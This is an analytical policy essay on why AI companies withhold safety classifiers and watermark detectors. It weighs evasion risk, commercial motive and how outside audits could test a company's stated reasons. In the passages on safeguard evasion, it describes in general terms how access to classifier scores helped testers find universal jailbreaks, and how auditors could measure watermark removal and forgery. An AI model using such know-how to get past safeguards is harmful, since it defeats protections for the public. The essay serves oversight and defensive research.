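The open classifiers mostly deal with the everyday problems of running an online service, such as threats, fraud and hate speech.

| | What it screens | Licence | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | Text, under any policy the operator writes | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy | Research preview of October 2025, in two sizes |
| Meta's Llama Guard | Text and images, in 14 categories of harm | Llama 4 Community License | Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters |
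| Google's ShieldGemma | Text in the first version, images in the second | Google's Gemma terms | ShieldGemma 2, released in March 2025 |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes models that show the reasoning behind each label and let an operator change the policy without retraining. OpenAI recommends them to developers who don't have enough examples to train a classifier for each risk. According to TechInformed, OpenAI based them on its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and the smaller one runs on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

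Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. Both scores are low. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on many labelled examples could do better on some complex risks, and that the new models might be too slow or expensive to check everything.

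Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as Meta's latest safeguard model and says it can run on a single graphics processor. The model screens both prompts and answers, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Mozilla.ai's guide *Llama Guard* says it labels each one safe or unsafe and names the category of harm, from violent crimes to misuse of tools that run code. One category covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so that subject alone doesn't make a classifier too dangerous to publish.

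ShieldGemma's first version, from 2024, checks text for sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. The second checks images for sexual, dangerous or violent content.

Publishing weights is also hard to reverse. In longform.social's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, supporters of gpt-oss-safeguard welcomed it as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn". OpenAI could take its 2023 text classifier offline in a day, but it couldn't recall every copy of the gpt-oss-safeguard models if a serious weakness appeared.

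### Whether a private copy would help attackers

The evasion argument is stronger for safeguard classifiers than for text watermarks, which people can usually remove without a detector. Someone who wants forbidden help from Claude has to get past its classifiers, and every failed attempt on Anthropic's servers leaves a record. Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks so slow and difficult to develop that it can notice and stop them before people use them at scale, though it doesn't expect to prevent every one. An attacker with a private copy of the classifiers could practise for months without Anthropic noticing.

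Inside information about a classifier can help people attack it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the American and British governments' AI institutes early versions of its classifiers, details of their design and direct access to their scores. The testers used the scores to refine their attacks and found several universal jailbreaks. They were also unusually skilled, so their access only partly explains their success.

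By comparison, Sharma and colleagues told their 405 invited testers how the system was built but gave them no classifier scores, and none found a universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours. In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the first of eight questions, but only four got past all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. This suggests that describing the design is fairly safe, while giving unlimited access to scores is much riskier. For watermarks, Milis and colleagues found a similar difference between giving verdicts and giving detailed scores.

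Even so, an attacker with a copy of the classifier would also need an attack that leaves Claude able to give a useful answer, and disguising a request often makes the answer worse. Claude's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one kind of disguise and to 32% with another. The newest system is even harder to practice against, because its probe works only with Claude's internal signals. Someone who stole or downloaded the second classifier could compute only part of the final score.

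Attackers can test their attacks on the open models as often as they like. An operator using gpt-oss-safeguard can still keep its policy secret, much as Google publishes its text-watermarking code but not Gemini's key. But an attacker can guess a policy against hate speech fairly well, so keeping it secret offers less protection than keeping a random key secret.

The hazard in the training data is a more convincing reason for secrecy. To teach the classifier what to block, Anthropic had an unrestricted model write harmful answers about weapons. Some are probably wrong, but publishing thousands of them would still be reckless. This reason doesn't apply to the harmless examples, which come from rules Anthropic has already published. Releasing them could help other developers reduce false refusals, though borderline examples would also show attackers where the boundary lies.

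### Sharing with other companies

Smaller developers can follow Anthropic's method, but they may lack an unrestricted model to write the examples and the money for testing. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty programme, and staff time must have cost far more. Open models spare developers much of this work for everyday moderation, but they are a weaker substitute for a classifier that has withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people looking for weapons information.

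How much these developers need such a classifier depends on what their own models can do. If a model can't help with a weapon, blocking weapons questions achieves little. A shared classifier also works only when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because people who can download the model can leave the classifier out.

Anthropic could share its classifiers or training data with a few trusted developers under a confidentiality agreement. This would avoid most of the danger of publication, but Anthropic would lose just as much competitive advantage. A company's willingness to share this way is therefore evidence of whether it withholds the tools for safety or for competitive advantage. The training data would be more useful than the weights because, as Sharma and colleagues note, other kinds of safeguard can learn from the same examples.

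A lab could object in good faith even to limited sharing. PhotoDNA leaked after Microsoft gave it to many approved organisations. If several companies used the same classifier, one successful attack might work against all of them. They could reduce that risk by training different classifiers on the shared data.

Existing arrangements seem better suited to sharing warnings than tools. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement among its members that covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. Small developers outside the Forum would get little from a private exchange between its members.

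### Danger or commercial value

A better safeguard is worth a lot of money. Anthropic limited its first model of Fable's class to selected partners in April 2026, and opened Fable to everyone only when it considered its safeguards strong enough. A rival with equally good classifiers could release a powerful model sooner, or annoy fewer customers with refusals. But Anthropic published the methods that made its classifiers cheaper, which a company interested only in staying ahead of its rivals would have kept secret.

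Some of Fable's safeguards also protect Anthropic's business more directly. One blocks attempts to copy Claude's abilities into other models by training them on Claude's answers. Anthropic says it does this because companies in authoritarian countries could release the copies without safeguards, but copying would also create cheaper competitors.

Another safeguard limited Claude's help with building frontier language models. Anthropic explained that recent models can speed up their own development, and noted that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic and did not tell users when it applied. Willison reported the next day that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and promised to make the restriction visible. The public learned of it only because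 Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company's classifiers block only what is dangerous if the company keeps them private.

The open classifiers also benefit the companies that make them. Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to work with its Llama 4 models, so giving it away makes those models easier to adopt. OpenAI helped found ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety tools for smaller platforms, and gains goodwill from supporting it. Neither company loses much by publishing a general moderation tool.

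OpenAI is the most informative case because it published its general classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, but doesn't seem to have released the system that screens its own models for dangerous biology. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes that system as a quick topic check followed by a classifier that uses more compute. OpenAI could build an open version from the same models as gpt-oss-safeguard, so the need to protect a commercial model doesn't fully explain the difference. The greater danger is a plausible explanation, but a good biology classifier is also more valuable to a rival developer than a tool for moderating a forum.

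## What public evidence says about motive

A developer will keep its detector closed if it fears that the tool will lead to false accusations or drive away customers. It will probably give the same explanation in either case, because few companies would admit to withholding a safety tool to protect their sales. Outsiders therefore learn little about motive from the decision alone. They need other facts, such as where the developer released the tool and what it had promised beforehand.

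### Weighing a fact

A fact is evidence about motive only if it is more probable under one motive than under another. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

ratio = P(fact | principle) / P(fact | self-interest).

The numerator is the probability of the fact if concern for other people was the lab's deciding motive, and the denominator is its probability if commercial interest was. Multiplying the earlier odds that concern for others was the deciding motive by this ratio gives the new odds.

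Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a developer is principled rather than self-interested, then learns that it gives vetted users free access to its detector, although no law requires this. If 80% of principled developers would do that and 40% of self-interested ones would, the odds double to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the developer is principled. The observer then learns that the developer opens the tool to the public only where a law compels it. If 30% of principled developers would limit public access this way and 90% of self-interested ones would, the odds fall to a third of their previous value, which is 2 to 3, or a 40% chance.

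These percentages are all assumptions, and changing them changes the answer. Someone who thinks 60% of principled developers would begin with the legal minimum, perhaps to learn from one region first, gets 57% instead of 40%. Much of the disagreement about OpenAI's European launch is over what share of principled developers would begin that way.

Observers can also easily count the same evidence twice. OpenAI's text watermark is on by default only in the EU, and OpenAI announced it two months after the EU's rules began to apply. Both facts follow from a single decision to do what the law required, so an observer who knows the first learns very little from the second. If each had a likelihood ratio of a third, treating them as independent would wrongly cut the odds to a ninth of their previous value.

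### When the law requires the same conduct

Since August 2026, free vetted access has lost nearly all its value as evidence of motive. The EU's Code of Practice requires it, so almost every signatory will provide it whatever its motive. If the probabilities of providing it under the two motives are now 98% and 96%, the ratio is 1.02. The observer in the example can no longer double the odds, which leaves them at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

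On its support page, Anthropic ties its private preview to EU law, so the preview is evidence of little besides compliance. The lack of a fee isn't informative either, since the Code requires detection to be free in principle, as Freshfields notes.

The Code's wording helps identify which acts are still informative about motive. Bontcheva and colleagues use "will" for measures signatories must take, "encouraged" for voluntary measures they recommend, and "may" for options and flexibility. The Code requires access for verified experts but only permits restricting a text detector to them, so a company that restricts it has made a choice. So has a company that takes up an optional measure, such as building a forensic detector or advancing the state of the art.

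Anthropic has gone slightly beyond the Code's list of experts by also giving access to selected businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output. This helps those businesses obey the law, but they are also Anthropic's customers, so the access is consistent with either motive.

Companies also had some influence on what the law would require. In a statement supporting the Code, OpenAI says it contributed to the drafting alongside hundreds of others. Bontcheva and colleagues took comments from more than 187 participants over three rounds. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI asked for the exception for text detectors. If it did, its use of the exception would be weaker evidence that the law constrained it.

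### When both reasons are real

So far the example has treated principle and self-interest as alternatives, but a developer can have both. Whether a reason was operative depends on what the developer would have done without it, and there are four possibilities:

| How the reasons combine | Without the ethical reason | Without the commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ethical reason is strong enough | Releases | Withholds |
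| Only the commercial reason is strong enough | Withholds | Releases |
| Either is enough by itself | Withholds | Withholds |
| They are enough only together | Releases | Releases |

Evidence that a company worried about its customers doesn't distinguish between these rows. The Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI's user survey and the June 2024 meeting makes it likely that commercial worries had some influence, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have launched the watermark if the survey had come out differently.

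Some facts support both a technical and a commercial reason for withholding a tool. Willison (2024) pointed out that several companies offered highly capable models without watermarks, so a determined cheat could simply use another one. Those alternatives made a watermark on ChatGPT both less effective and a competitive disadvantage.

A company can also sincerely believe that watermarking is good for society and still lose by doing it. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance (2026)* observes that the party paying to embed the mark may not be the one that benefits from checking it. A developer gains from marking only if its share of the total benefit is greater than its cost. If the total benefit is 100 and the developer receives 10% of it, a developer with a cost of 30 would spend 30 to get 10, even though the total benefit far exceeds the cost. If a rule that binds its rivals reduces the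 cost to 5, the same developer will mark its text willingly.

Companies that receive AI text have different incentives from those that generate it. Axios reports that the newsletter service Substack has built in Pangram's detectors and that LinkedIn is testing a button labelled "seems like AI slop". *From Forensics to Ecosystems (2026)*, a paper on using watermarks for oversight, argues that AI providers often have little motivation to produce evidence that implicates their own tools. Google both generates text with Gemini and has to sort through other people's text in Search, which may be one reason it watermarked its text so early.

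### Cases where one reason was missing

The most useful cases are those in which one reason disappeared and the other remained. OpenAI launched its watermark in the EU, but the rules there changed three things at once. They reduced the competitive disadvantage of marking text, made the watermark more useful by leaving people fewer unmarked chatbots to switch to, and added the threat of a fine. The launch therefore doesn't isolate one reason, and nobody can say which change led to it.

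Events outside the EU are a little easier to interpret. Now that Google and Anthropic mark text worldwide, OpenAI has less reason to fear losing users to unmarked rivals, but it still doesn't watermark text by default outside the EU. One possible reason is that leaving ChatGPT's text unmarked can now attract customers who are annoyed by Claude's watermark.

Microsoft seems to have little commercial reason to keep PhotoDNA's algorithm secret, since it licenses the tool for free. The danger of evasion can therefore be enough by itself to keep a tool closed, and not every closed detector should be treated as a disguised business decision. Evasion is a more serious danger for PhotoDNA, though, because helping someone hide abuse images is far worse than helping a student hide an essay's origin.

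The ethical reason for withholding OpenAI's image detector weakened because Google's watermark made errors much rarer. OpenAI released a public tool the day it adopted that watermark. We would expect this timing if errors had been a real obstacle, but the legal deadline was also near.

### Seven tests

Several kinds of public fact can shift the odds:

- Reasons: the developer gives specific reasons that outsiders can check.
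- Error rates: it publishes how often the tool is wrong.
- Condition: it says what would have to change before it released the tool.
- Consistency: it applies the same reasoning to its other products and in other regions.
- Milder options: it tries arrangements that would avoid the harm it fears without closing the tool completely.
- Cost: it accepts a loss that a purely self-interested company would avoid.
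- Timing: it acts or explains itself before a law or a journalist forces it to.

OpenAI's October statement contains both kinds of reason. Outsiders with access can check the claim that its detector misses watermarks. The remark that "views about their benefits and responsible uses are still developing" gives them little to check, because it will be true for as long as anyone disagrees.

Research on corporate disclosure helps interpret a company's silence about its error rate. If five companies have detectors that miss 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of marked passages, and none publishes its rate, customers will assume the average, 27%. The three best companies therefore gain by publishing. The remaining two average 50%, so the one with 40% gains by publishing too. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers can infer that its rate is the highest. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul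 Milgrom each set out a version of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981.

The argument assumes that companies have measured their error rates, that readers believe the figures and that publishing them is easy. The first assumption is reasonable because the Code requires signatories to test their tools and show authorities the results. Anthropic's silence about its text detector therefore suggests that the figures are unflattering, or at least that it sees little to gain from publishing them. But poor figures would support its decision to restrict the detector. For the same reason, OpenAI's openness is a little less impressive, since publishing a 17% detection rate for edited text both informed the public and strengthened OpenAI's case for a closed detector.

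A stated condition for release works as a commitment. If a company promised to open its detector once it caught 95% of 400-token passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%, people would notice if it met the target and did nothing. A company that expected to look for new excuses would avoid such a promise. OpenAI has made promises of this kind. According to Rijo, it said it would release textGrain as open source and add details to its technical report "in the coming weeks". Anthropic plans to widen access to its detector "over time", which sets no deadline.

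Checking for consistency is useful because people can deceive themselves. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people who want to reach a conclusion still need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Staff who would rather not release a detector can therefore find a good reason and sincerely believe it. A double standard may reveal this. OpenAI keeps its text detector off the web because the detector makes mistakes, but offers ChatGPT to everyone with a warning that it makes mistakes. A decent reply is that a chatbot's error mostly affects the person who chose to use it, while a detector's error affects someone who didn't.

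OpenAI's objection to text watermarks is harder to reconcile with its handling of its own images. In 2024 it objected that bad actors could trivially circumvent a text watermark. Earlier that year it had begun adding metadata to its images, although it acknowledged that people could remove that too. It did say it was prioritizing images and audio because they were widely considered riskier.

Milder options are informative when they would avoid the exact harm that a developer fears. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* recommends using watermarks to monitor AI content across a whole information ecosystem, not to identify individual items. OpenAI could, for instance, estimate how many product reviews carry its mark without naming a single reviewer. Nobody would face an accusation, and known error rates could be corrected for. If a detector flags a share q of all reviews, the estimated share that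 is marked is

(q − f) / (d − f),

where d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate. With OpenAI's published rates of 80% and 1%, a flagged share of 5% implies that about 5.1% of the reviews are marked. If people had edited them enough to reduce detection to 17%, the estimate would be 25%, so the result would need a wide margin of error. But a company that refused to allow even this could hardly blame stigma. The paper expects providers to have little enthusiasm for such totals either, because those also implicate their tools.

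In 2024 OpenAI preferred to explore metadata for text, which it said would produce no false positives because it is cryptographically signed. But plain text can't carry metadata, so the signature would be lost when a student pasted an answer into an essay. Metadata would therefore expose hardly anyone, which would suit a company worried about its users. A research team might also explore it in good faith, and OpenAI described the work as at an early stage.

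Willingness to harm its own business is the sign of good motives that a self-interested company finds hardest to fake. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance (2025)* argues that companies can improve their reputations by announcing watermarks without disclosing technical details or letting anyone verify them, so an announcement is weak evidence. Anthropic's worldwide marking is somewhat better evidence because it angered paying customers. But the company marks worldwide only because it can't yet limit the mark by region, so the signal is still weak.

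Evidence from timing needs similar care. OpenAI's explanation for shelving its watermark is dated 4 August 2024, the day The Decoder (2024) covered the Journal's report. By then, releasing the watermark was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button". Google's timing looks much better. It announced its text watermark on 14 May 2024, according to the digital agency Opace, more than two years before the EU required one. But the EU's governments gave the AI Act their final approval a week after the announcement, so Google could already expect the requirement.

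### The cases compared

In this table, + means the public facts favour principle as the motive, − means they favour self-interest, and ± means they are mixed. The marks are judgements, and others could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Case | Reasons | Error rates | Condition | Consistency | Milder options | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text classifier, 2023 | + | + | − | ± | − | ± | + |
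| OpenAI's shelved watermark, 2023–24 | ± | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| OpenAI's text detector, 2026 | + | + | − | − | ± | ± | − |
| Anthropic's text detector | − | − | − | + | ± | ± | − |
| Google's text detector | − | ± | − | ± | − | ± | + |
| OpenAI's DALL-E 3 classifier | + | + | ± | + | + | ± | ± |
| Microsoft's PhotoDNA | ± | ± | − | + | + | + | + |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | ± | + | − | ± | ± | + | + |

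Every minus sign has an innocent explanation, and some of these are quite good:

| Case | Minus sign for | Strongest innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All except the DALL-E 3 classifier | Condition | A target may soon be out of date, and some dangers have no end date. |
| Text classifier | Milder options | A stricter threshold would have caught even less than 26% of AI text. |
| Shelved watermark | Error rates | Companies rarely publish tests of products they haven't launched. |
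| Shelved watermark | Consistency | OpenAI considered fake images and audio more dangerous than text. |
| Shelved watermark | Milder options | Even a restricted detector is useless until the company marks its text, which was itself in dispute. |
| Shelved watermark | Cost | A mark that is easy to remove may not be worth losing users over. |
| Shelved watermark | Timing | OpenAI had already discussed its text research in a case study for the Partnership on AI. |
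| OpenAI's text detector, 2026 | Consistency | Starting in one region limits the damage if the watermark causes problems. |
| OpenAI's text detector, 2026 | Timing | A watermark does more good once rivals have to use one too. |
| Anthropic's text detector | Reasons | Anthropic said in August that it was still working out how to offer the service. |
| Anthropic's text detector | Error rates | The detector is in preview, so its error rates may still be changing. |
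| Anthropic's text detector | Timing | Anthropic began when the rules did, and marked text in more places than they required. |
| Google's text detector | Reasons | Google may be waiting to add text to its cloud detection service. |
| Google's text detector | Milder options | Those who tested text detection may still have private access. |

Counting the signs of self-interest would be a mistake, because some are about as likely when a developer is principled. In almost every case, including PhotoDNA, where the commercial motive is weakest, the developer stated no condition for releasing the tool. Principled developers evidently don't state conditions either, so the lack of one is poor evidence of self-interest. OpenAI's decision to leave text unmarked outside the EU is more informative, because its stated reasons apply equally inside the EU.

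The shelved watermark has the worst row, but it is also the only text watermark whose internal history journalists have described in any detail. Google and Anthropic may have had the same arguments about customers without anyone leaking them. More generally, a company that discloses more gives its critics more evidence to cite. For example, critics can cite OpenAI's 17% detection rate but have no such figure for Anthropic.

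With those allowances, PhotoDNA is the clearest case of restraint that doesn't depend on sales. Among these cases, a commercial reason is most likely to have made a difference in OpenAI's decision to shelve its watermark, though perhaps only in combination with real doubts about the tool. The Decoder went further in 2024, calling concern for OpenAI's business model the likely cause of the company's reluctance. The public facts about Google's and Anthropic's text detectors provide little evidence of motive either way, because neither company has publicly given a specific reason that can be tested, and the law now explains much of what they do.

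### Whether motive matters if the decision is right

One view is that a developer's motives don't matter, because whether a detector should be released depends on how well it works, including how often it wrongly accuses people, regardless of whether its developer is sincerely worried or cares only about revenue. People within a company also have different motives, and its managers and owners change, so studying what the company stands to gain may be a better way to predict its behaviour. Suspicion can do harm too, because companies that face hostile questions whenever they explain a decision may stop explaining.

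This view is right about the soundness of a reason, but it assumes outsiders can test the reason, and often they can't. Anthropic says it left certain details out of its classifier papers to preserve security, and a reader who can't see those details has to decide how far to trust the company. A record of giving reasons that later turned out to be convenient would rightly lower that trust.

Motive also affects what a company will probably do when circumstances change. Suppose a new method removes most of a text detector's errors, and no law forces the developer to open the detector. Suppose also that a principled developer would then have a 70% chance of opening it anyway, and a self-interested one a 10% chance. If there is a 40% chance that the developer is principled, as in the earlier example, the chance that it opens the detector voluntarily is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 34%. If there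 is an 80% chance that the developer is principled, the result is 58%. A regulator can use that difference when deciding whether to write a firm deadline into the next version of the Code.

Motive therefore matters less the more outsiders can check. Approved researchers can already generate marked text through OpenAI's API, edit it and run it through the detector. If they repeat the company's tests, readers can accept or reject the 17% figure without considering why OpenAI published it.

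## What an outside audit would have to examine

Researchers can repeat a company's tests to learn whether its reason for keeping a detector closed is true, but they can't learn from those tests whether the company would have opened the detector without that reason. Answering both questions takes two audits. In a technical audit, outsiders measure how well the detector works and how much harm public access would do. In a decision audit, they reconstruct how the company came to keep it closed. The auditors should report the results separately, because a company could do well in one audit and badly in the other.

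### Testing whether the reason is true

If a developer has restricted its text-watermark detector because the detector makes mistakes, the auditor needs marked text, unmarked text and marked text that someone has edited. The marked text should come from ordinary customer accounts, because samples supplied by the company might carry a stronger or weaker mark than the text the public gets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of AI systems can be right about the settings they examined and wrong about the ones people use. The unmarked text should include both human writing and the output of other companies' models.

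The test should be blind. Someone who doesn't run the detector should mix the texts and keep the list of which is which, and neither the person running the detector nor the company's staff should see it. The auditor should also record the detector's score for each text, not just its verdict. The auditor can then work out how many marked texts the detector would still catch at a stricter threshold, and whether a public service could work if it gave no verdict on uncertain passages.

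The audit should break down the results by length, subject and language. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice should already have many of these figures. The code (Bontcheva et al.) requires them to measure accuracy on content of varied length and meaning, and again after changes such as synonym replacement, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back.

The auditor should also compare groups of writers. A watermark detector has no obvious reason to flag one group's unaided writing more than another's, but formulaic writing is worth checking, since a phrase that matches the key by chance may match it again each time the writer repeats it. The larger concern is that the detector will correctly flag text that AI only polished. To measure this, the auditor could ask native and non-native writers to draft essays, let them use the chatbot as they normally would, and compare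 how often the detector flags each group. This would supply figures, which OpenAI did not give when it raised the concern in 2024.

### How many texts the auditor needs

False positives are the hardest errors to measure, because a good detector makes so few. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n unmarked texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. An auditor who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about

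f = 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A clean result on 300 texts therefore supports a rate below 1%. To support a rate below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 texts, and for 0.01% about 30,000.

A test that allows no false positives often fails good detectors. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 0.02%, one fifth of a 0.1% target, would still produce at least one false positive on 3,000 texts about 45% of the time. A test with 10,000 texts is fairer because the auditor can allow up to four false positives and still support a rate below 0.1%. The same detector would pass this test about 95% of the time, while one with an actual rate of 0.1% would pass only about 3% of the time.

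These figures assume that the texts are independent, so 3,000 passages by 3,000 writers are better than 30 passages from each of 100 writers. The figures also apply to one group at a time, so an auditor who wants to support a rate below 0.1% in each of six languages needs about 18,000 texts.

Measuring detection rates takes smaller samples. With 400 marked texts, the margin of error around a detection rate of 80% is about 4 percentage points. Four lengths (200, 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens), five subjects and six languages make 120 combinations, which at 400 texts each comes to 48,000 texts. These contain 36 million tokens, which would cost $360 to generate at an assumed price of $10 per million. The auditor can then edit copies of the same texts. Hiring people to write and edit by hand would cost far more, but the auditor needs them only for part of the sample.

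### Measuring how much public access helps evaders

To test the evasion argument, the auditor can randomly assign attackers to groups and ask them to remove the mark from the same passages without spoiling the meaning. One group gets no detector, a second gets a limited number of yes-or-no verdicts per day, a third gets unlimited verdicts, and a fourth gets full scores. Milis and colleagues have compared attackers with and without access to a detector, but an audit would use the company's own system and the limits the company could realistically impose.

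The difference between the groups matters more than how often attackers succeed. If attackers remove the watermark 70% of the time without a detector and 71% with limited access to one, the watermark is weak, but public access isn't the reason. The auditor would need about 1,250 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 70% to 75%, but only about 60 per group for a rise from 70% to 90%.

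The same groups can also try forgery, either by placing the mark on text the company's model never wrote or by changing what a marked passage says without losing the mark. Before any testing starts, the auditor should write down which results would count for and against each stated reason:

| Stated reason | Result that supports a closed detector | Result that favours limited public access |
|---|---|---|
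| Error | Too many false positives even on long passages | Few false positives if the detector declines to judge uncertain passages |
| Evasion | Removal succeeds much more often with limited queries | Removal succeeds about as often without a detector |
| Forgery | Forgery succeeds much more often with limited queries | Forgery succeeds about as often without a detector |
| Unfair effects | Among people who used AI equally lightly, second-language writers get more flags | Flags depend on how much the AI wrote, whoever used it |

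The auditor can't measure how many false accusations are too many. A regulator or the public has to decide that, preferably before anyone knows how the detector performs.

### Reconstructing the decision

A decision audit begins with a timeline. The auditor collects dated memos, test results, user surveys, revenue forecasts and meeting minutes, then works out what the decision-makers knew at each point. The records should also show who recommended release, who opposed it and who had final authority.

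An auditor would have to check whether staff raised the stated reason before anyone estimated the commercial cost. If so, they didn't invent it to hide that estimate. For OpenAI's shelved watermark, the auditor would look for the stigma argument in documents from before April 2023, the date of the user surveys that later leaked. Finding it there wouldn't prove that the argument decided the matter, since managers could have dismissed it and revived it when it became convenient. If the argument first appears later, staff may still have raised it in good faith, because it takes time to discover a harm.

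Records of what the company planned to do under other conditions are better evidence. A launch plan might include a condition that the detector would be released once its false positive rate fell below 0.1%. Meeting minutes might instead show that the company would release it if rivals marked their text too. In that case the company was acting on the commercial reason, and the ethical one wasn't enough by itself. Budgets can also help, because a company that withholds a detector only because of its errors has a good reason to pay people to reduce them. It would be odd if it had moved the engineers to other work.

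The auditor should examine rejected options just as closely. If someone proposed limiting access to approved researchers, which would have avoided most of the stated harm, the auditor should find out why managers turned it down.

Documents rarely settle such questions without interviews. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The auditor could interview each participant separately, before showing them any records, and ask what would have changed their mind. If the engineers name an error rate and the executives name a competitor's launch, who had the final say matters a great deal. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs expertise in every role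 it examines. A decision audit therefore needs someone who can judge a revenue forecast, as well as people who understand watermarks.

### What the records can hide

A company that chooses which records to hand over can leave out those that contradict its stated reasons. The auditor should therefore choose the records, for instance by requesting every message about the watermark that six named people sent between two dates. This would still miss phone calls and deleted chats.

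Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how much trust an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors test one system for a few weeks and take most of the company's statements at face value. Most of the technical audit would fit at this level. A decision audit needs at least the second level, where auditors spend months examining decision records and interviewing staff but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At the third level, auditors can examine any decision and have continuous access to relevant internal messages, but Brundage and colleagues consider such audits very difficult today.

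Audits can also change the records. Staff who expect an outsider to read their memos will write down respectable reasons and discuss sales in person. A decision audit is therefore likely to reveal more about decisions made before staff expected to be audited.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings. According to Krywko, Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. These terms might work for a technical audit, but in a decision audit the company could redact the most important evidence, because the revenue forecast is proprietary and the lawyers' advice is privileged. A better rule would let the auditor read the forecast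 and publish only whether it influenced the decision.

### Who could do it now

No single institution is well placed to do both audits:

| | Can test the detector | Can obtain internal records | Independent of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authorities | Yes | Those relevant to compliance | Yes |
| Courts | Through experts | Those relevant to a lawsuit | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes, through their work | Only what they already have access to | No, but they may act against its wishes |
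| Journalists | If the company approves them | Only through leaks | Usually |
| Independent auditors | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Partly, if the company pays them |

Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the detection rules of the EU's AI Act, are best placed to carry out a technical audit. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, signatories must test their marking and detection tools before launch and regularly afterwards. They must also give an authority their compliance documents and access to the tools if it makes a reasoned request. Access to the tools matters more, because the documents need only describe the company's measures "at a high level". The Code allows companies to bring in independent testers but doesn't require it.

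EU product law also lets these authorities demand documents relevant to compliance and inspect premises without notice. But the Code allows a company to restrict an unreliable text detector whatever its motive, so an authority would struggle to justify demanding a revenue forecast. The grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December 2026, so regulators have had little time to use their powers on those systems.

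Courts can reach further into a company's files. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge settles disputes about what is relevant. But someone first has to bring a case in which the decision to withhold a tool matters. For example, a fraud victim might argue that the company could have made its text detectable and chose not to. The process is slow, but lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s made millions of pages of internal documents public. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), used the tobacco case to argue that transparency alone is not enough. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of its founders' emails public, though these concern how the company was set up and run.

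Employees may already know why their company withheld a text detector, but California's new AI whistleblower law gives them little protection if they disclose the reason. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff responsible for addressing the most serious safety incidents when they report a breach of the act or a danger from a "catastrophic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this means a risk of certain kinds of incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Shelving a watermark wouldn't meet that definition, though secretly disabling a weapons classifier might.

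California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, such as a failure to provide an image detector that the state requires. Neither law covers contractors, and neither lists journalists among the people employees may safely report to. The Institute for Law & AI also criticises the $10,000 maximum fine for retaliation as far too small to deter a large developer.

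SB 53 contains a useful model for judging motives. According to the text published by FindLaw, an employee who sues only has to show that their report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This is close to asking whether the company's stated reason was enough by itself, and it puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds the records.

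Journalists can't compel anyone to hand over documents, but the Wall Street Journal's leaked material is the best public evidence of how a company decided to shelve a watermark. That evidence may be incomplete, because whoever leaks documents chooses which ones to release. Journalists are well placed to do the technical audit, because the Code gives them and independent researchers free, unlimited use of the companies' detectors. An approved newsroom working with a university could run the 3,000-text test now, although they couldn't try other thresholds if a detector returned only verdicts.

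### Independent auditors

Private auditors have no general right to enter an AI company, so they depend on contracts with it. Fortune (2026) reported in January on the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. AVERI promotes audits of leading AI developers and plans some pilots, but Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it doesn't mainly aim to be the auditor itself.

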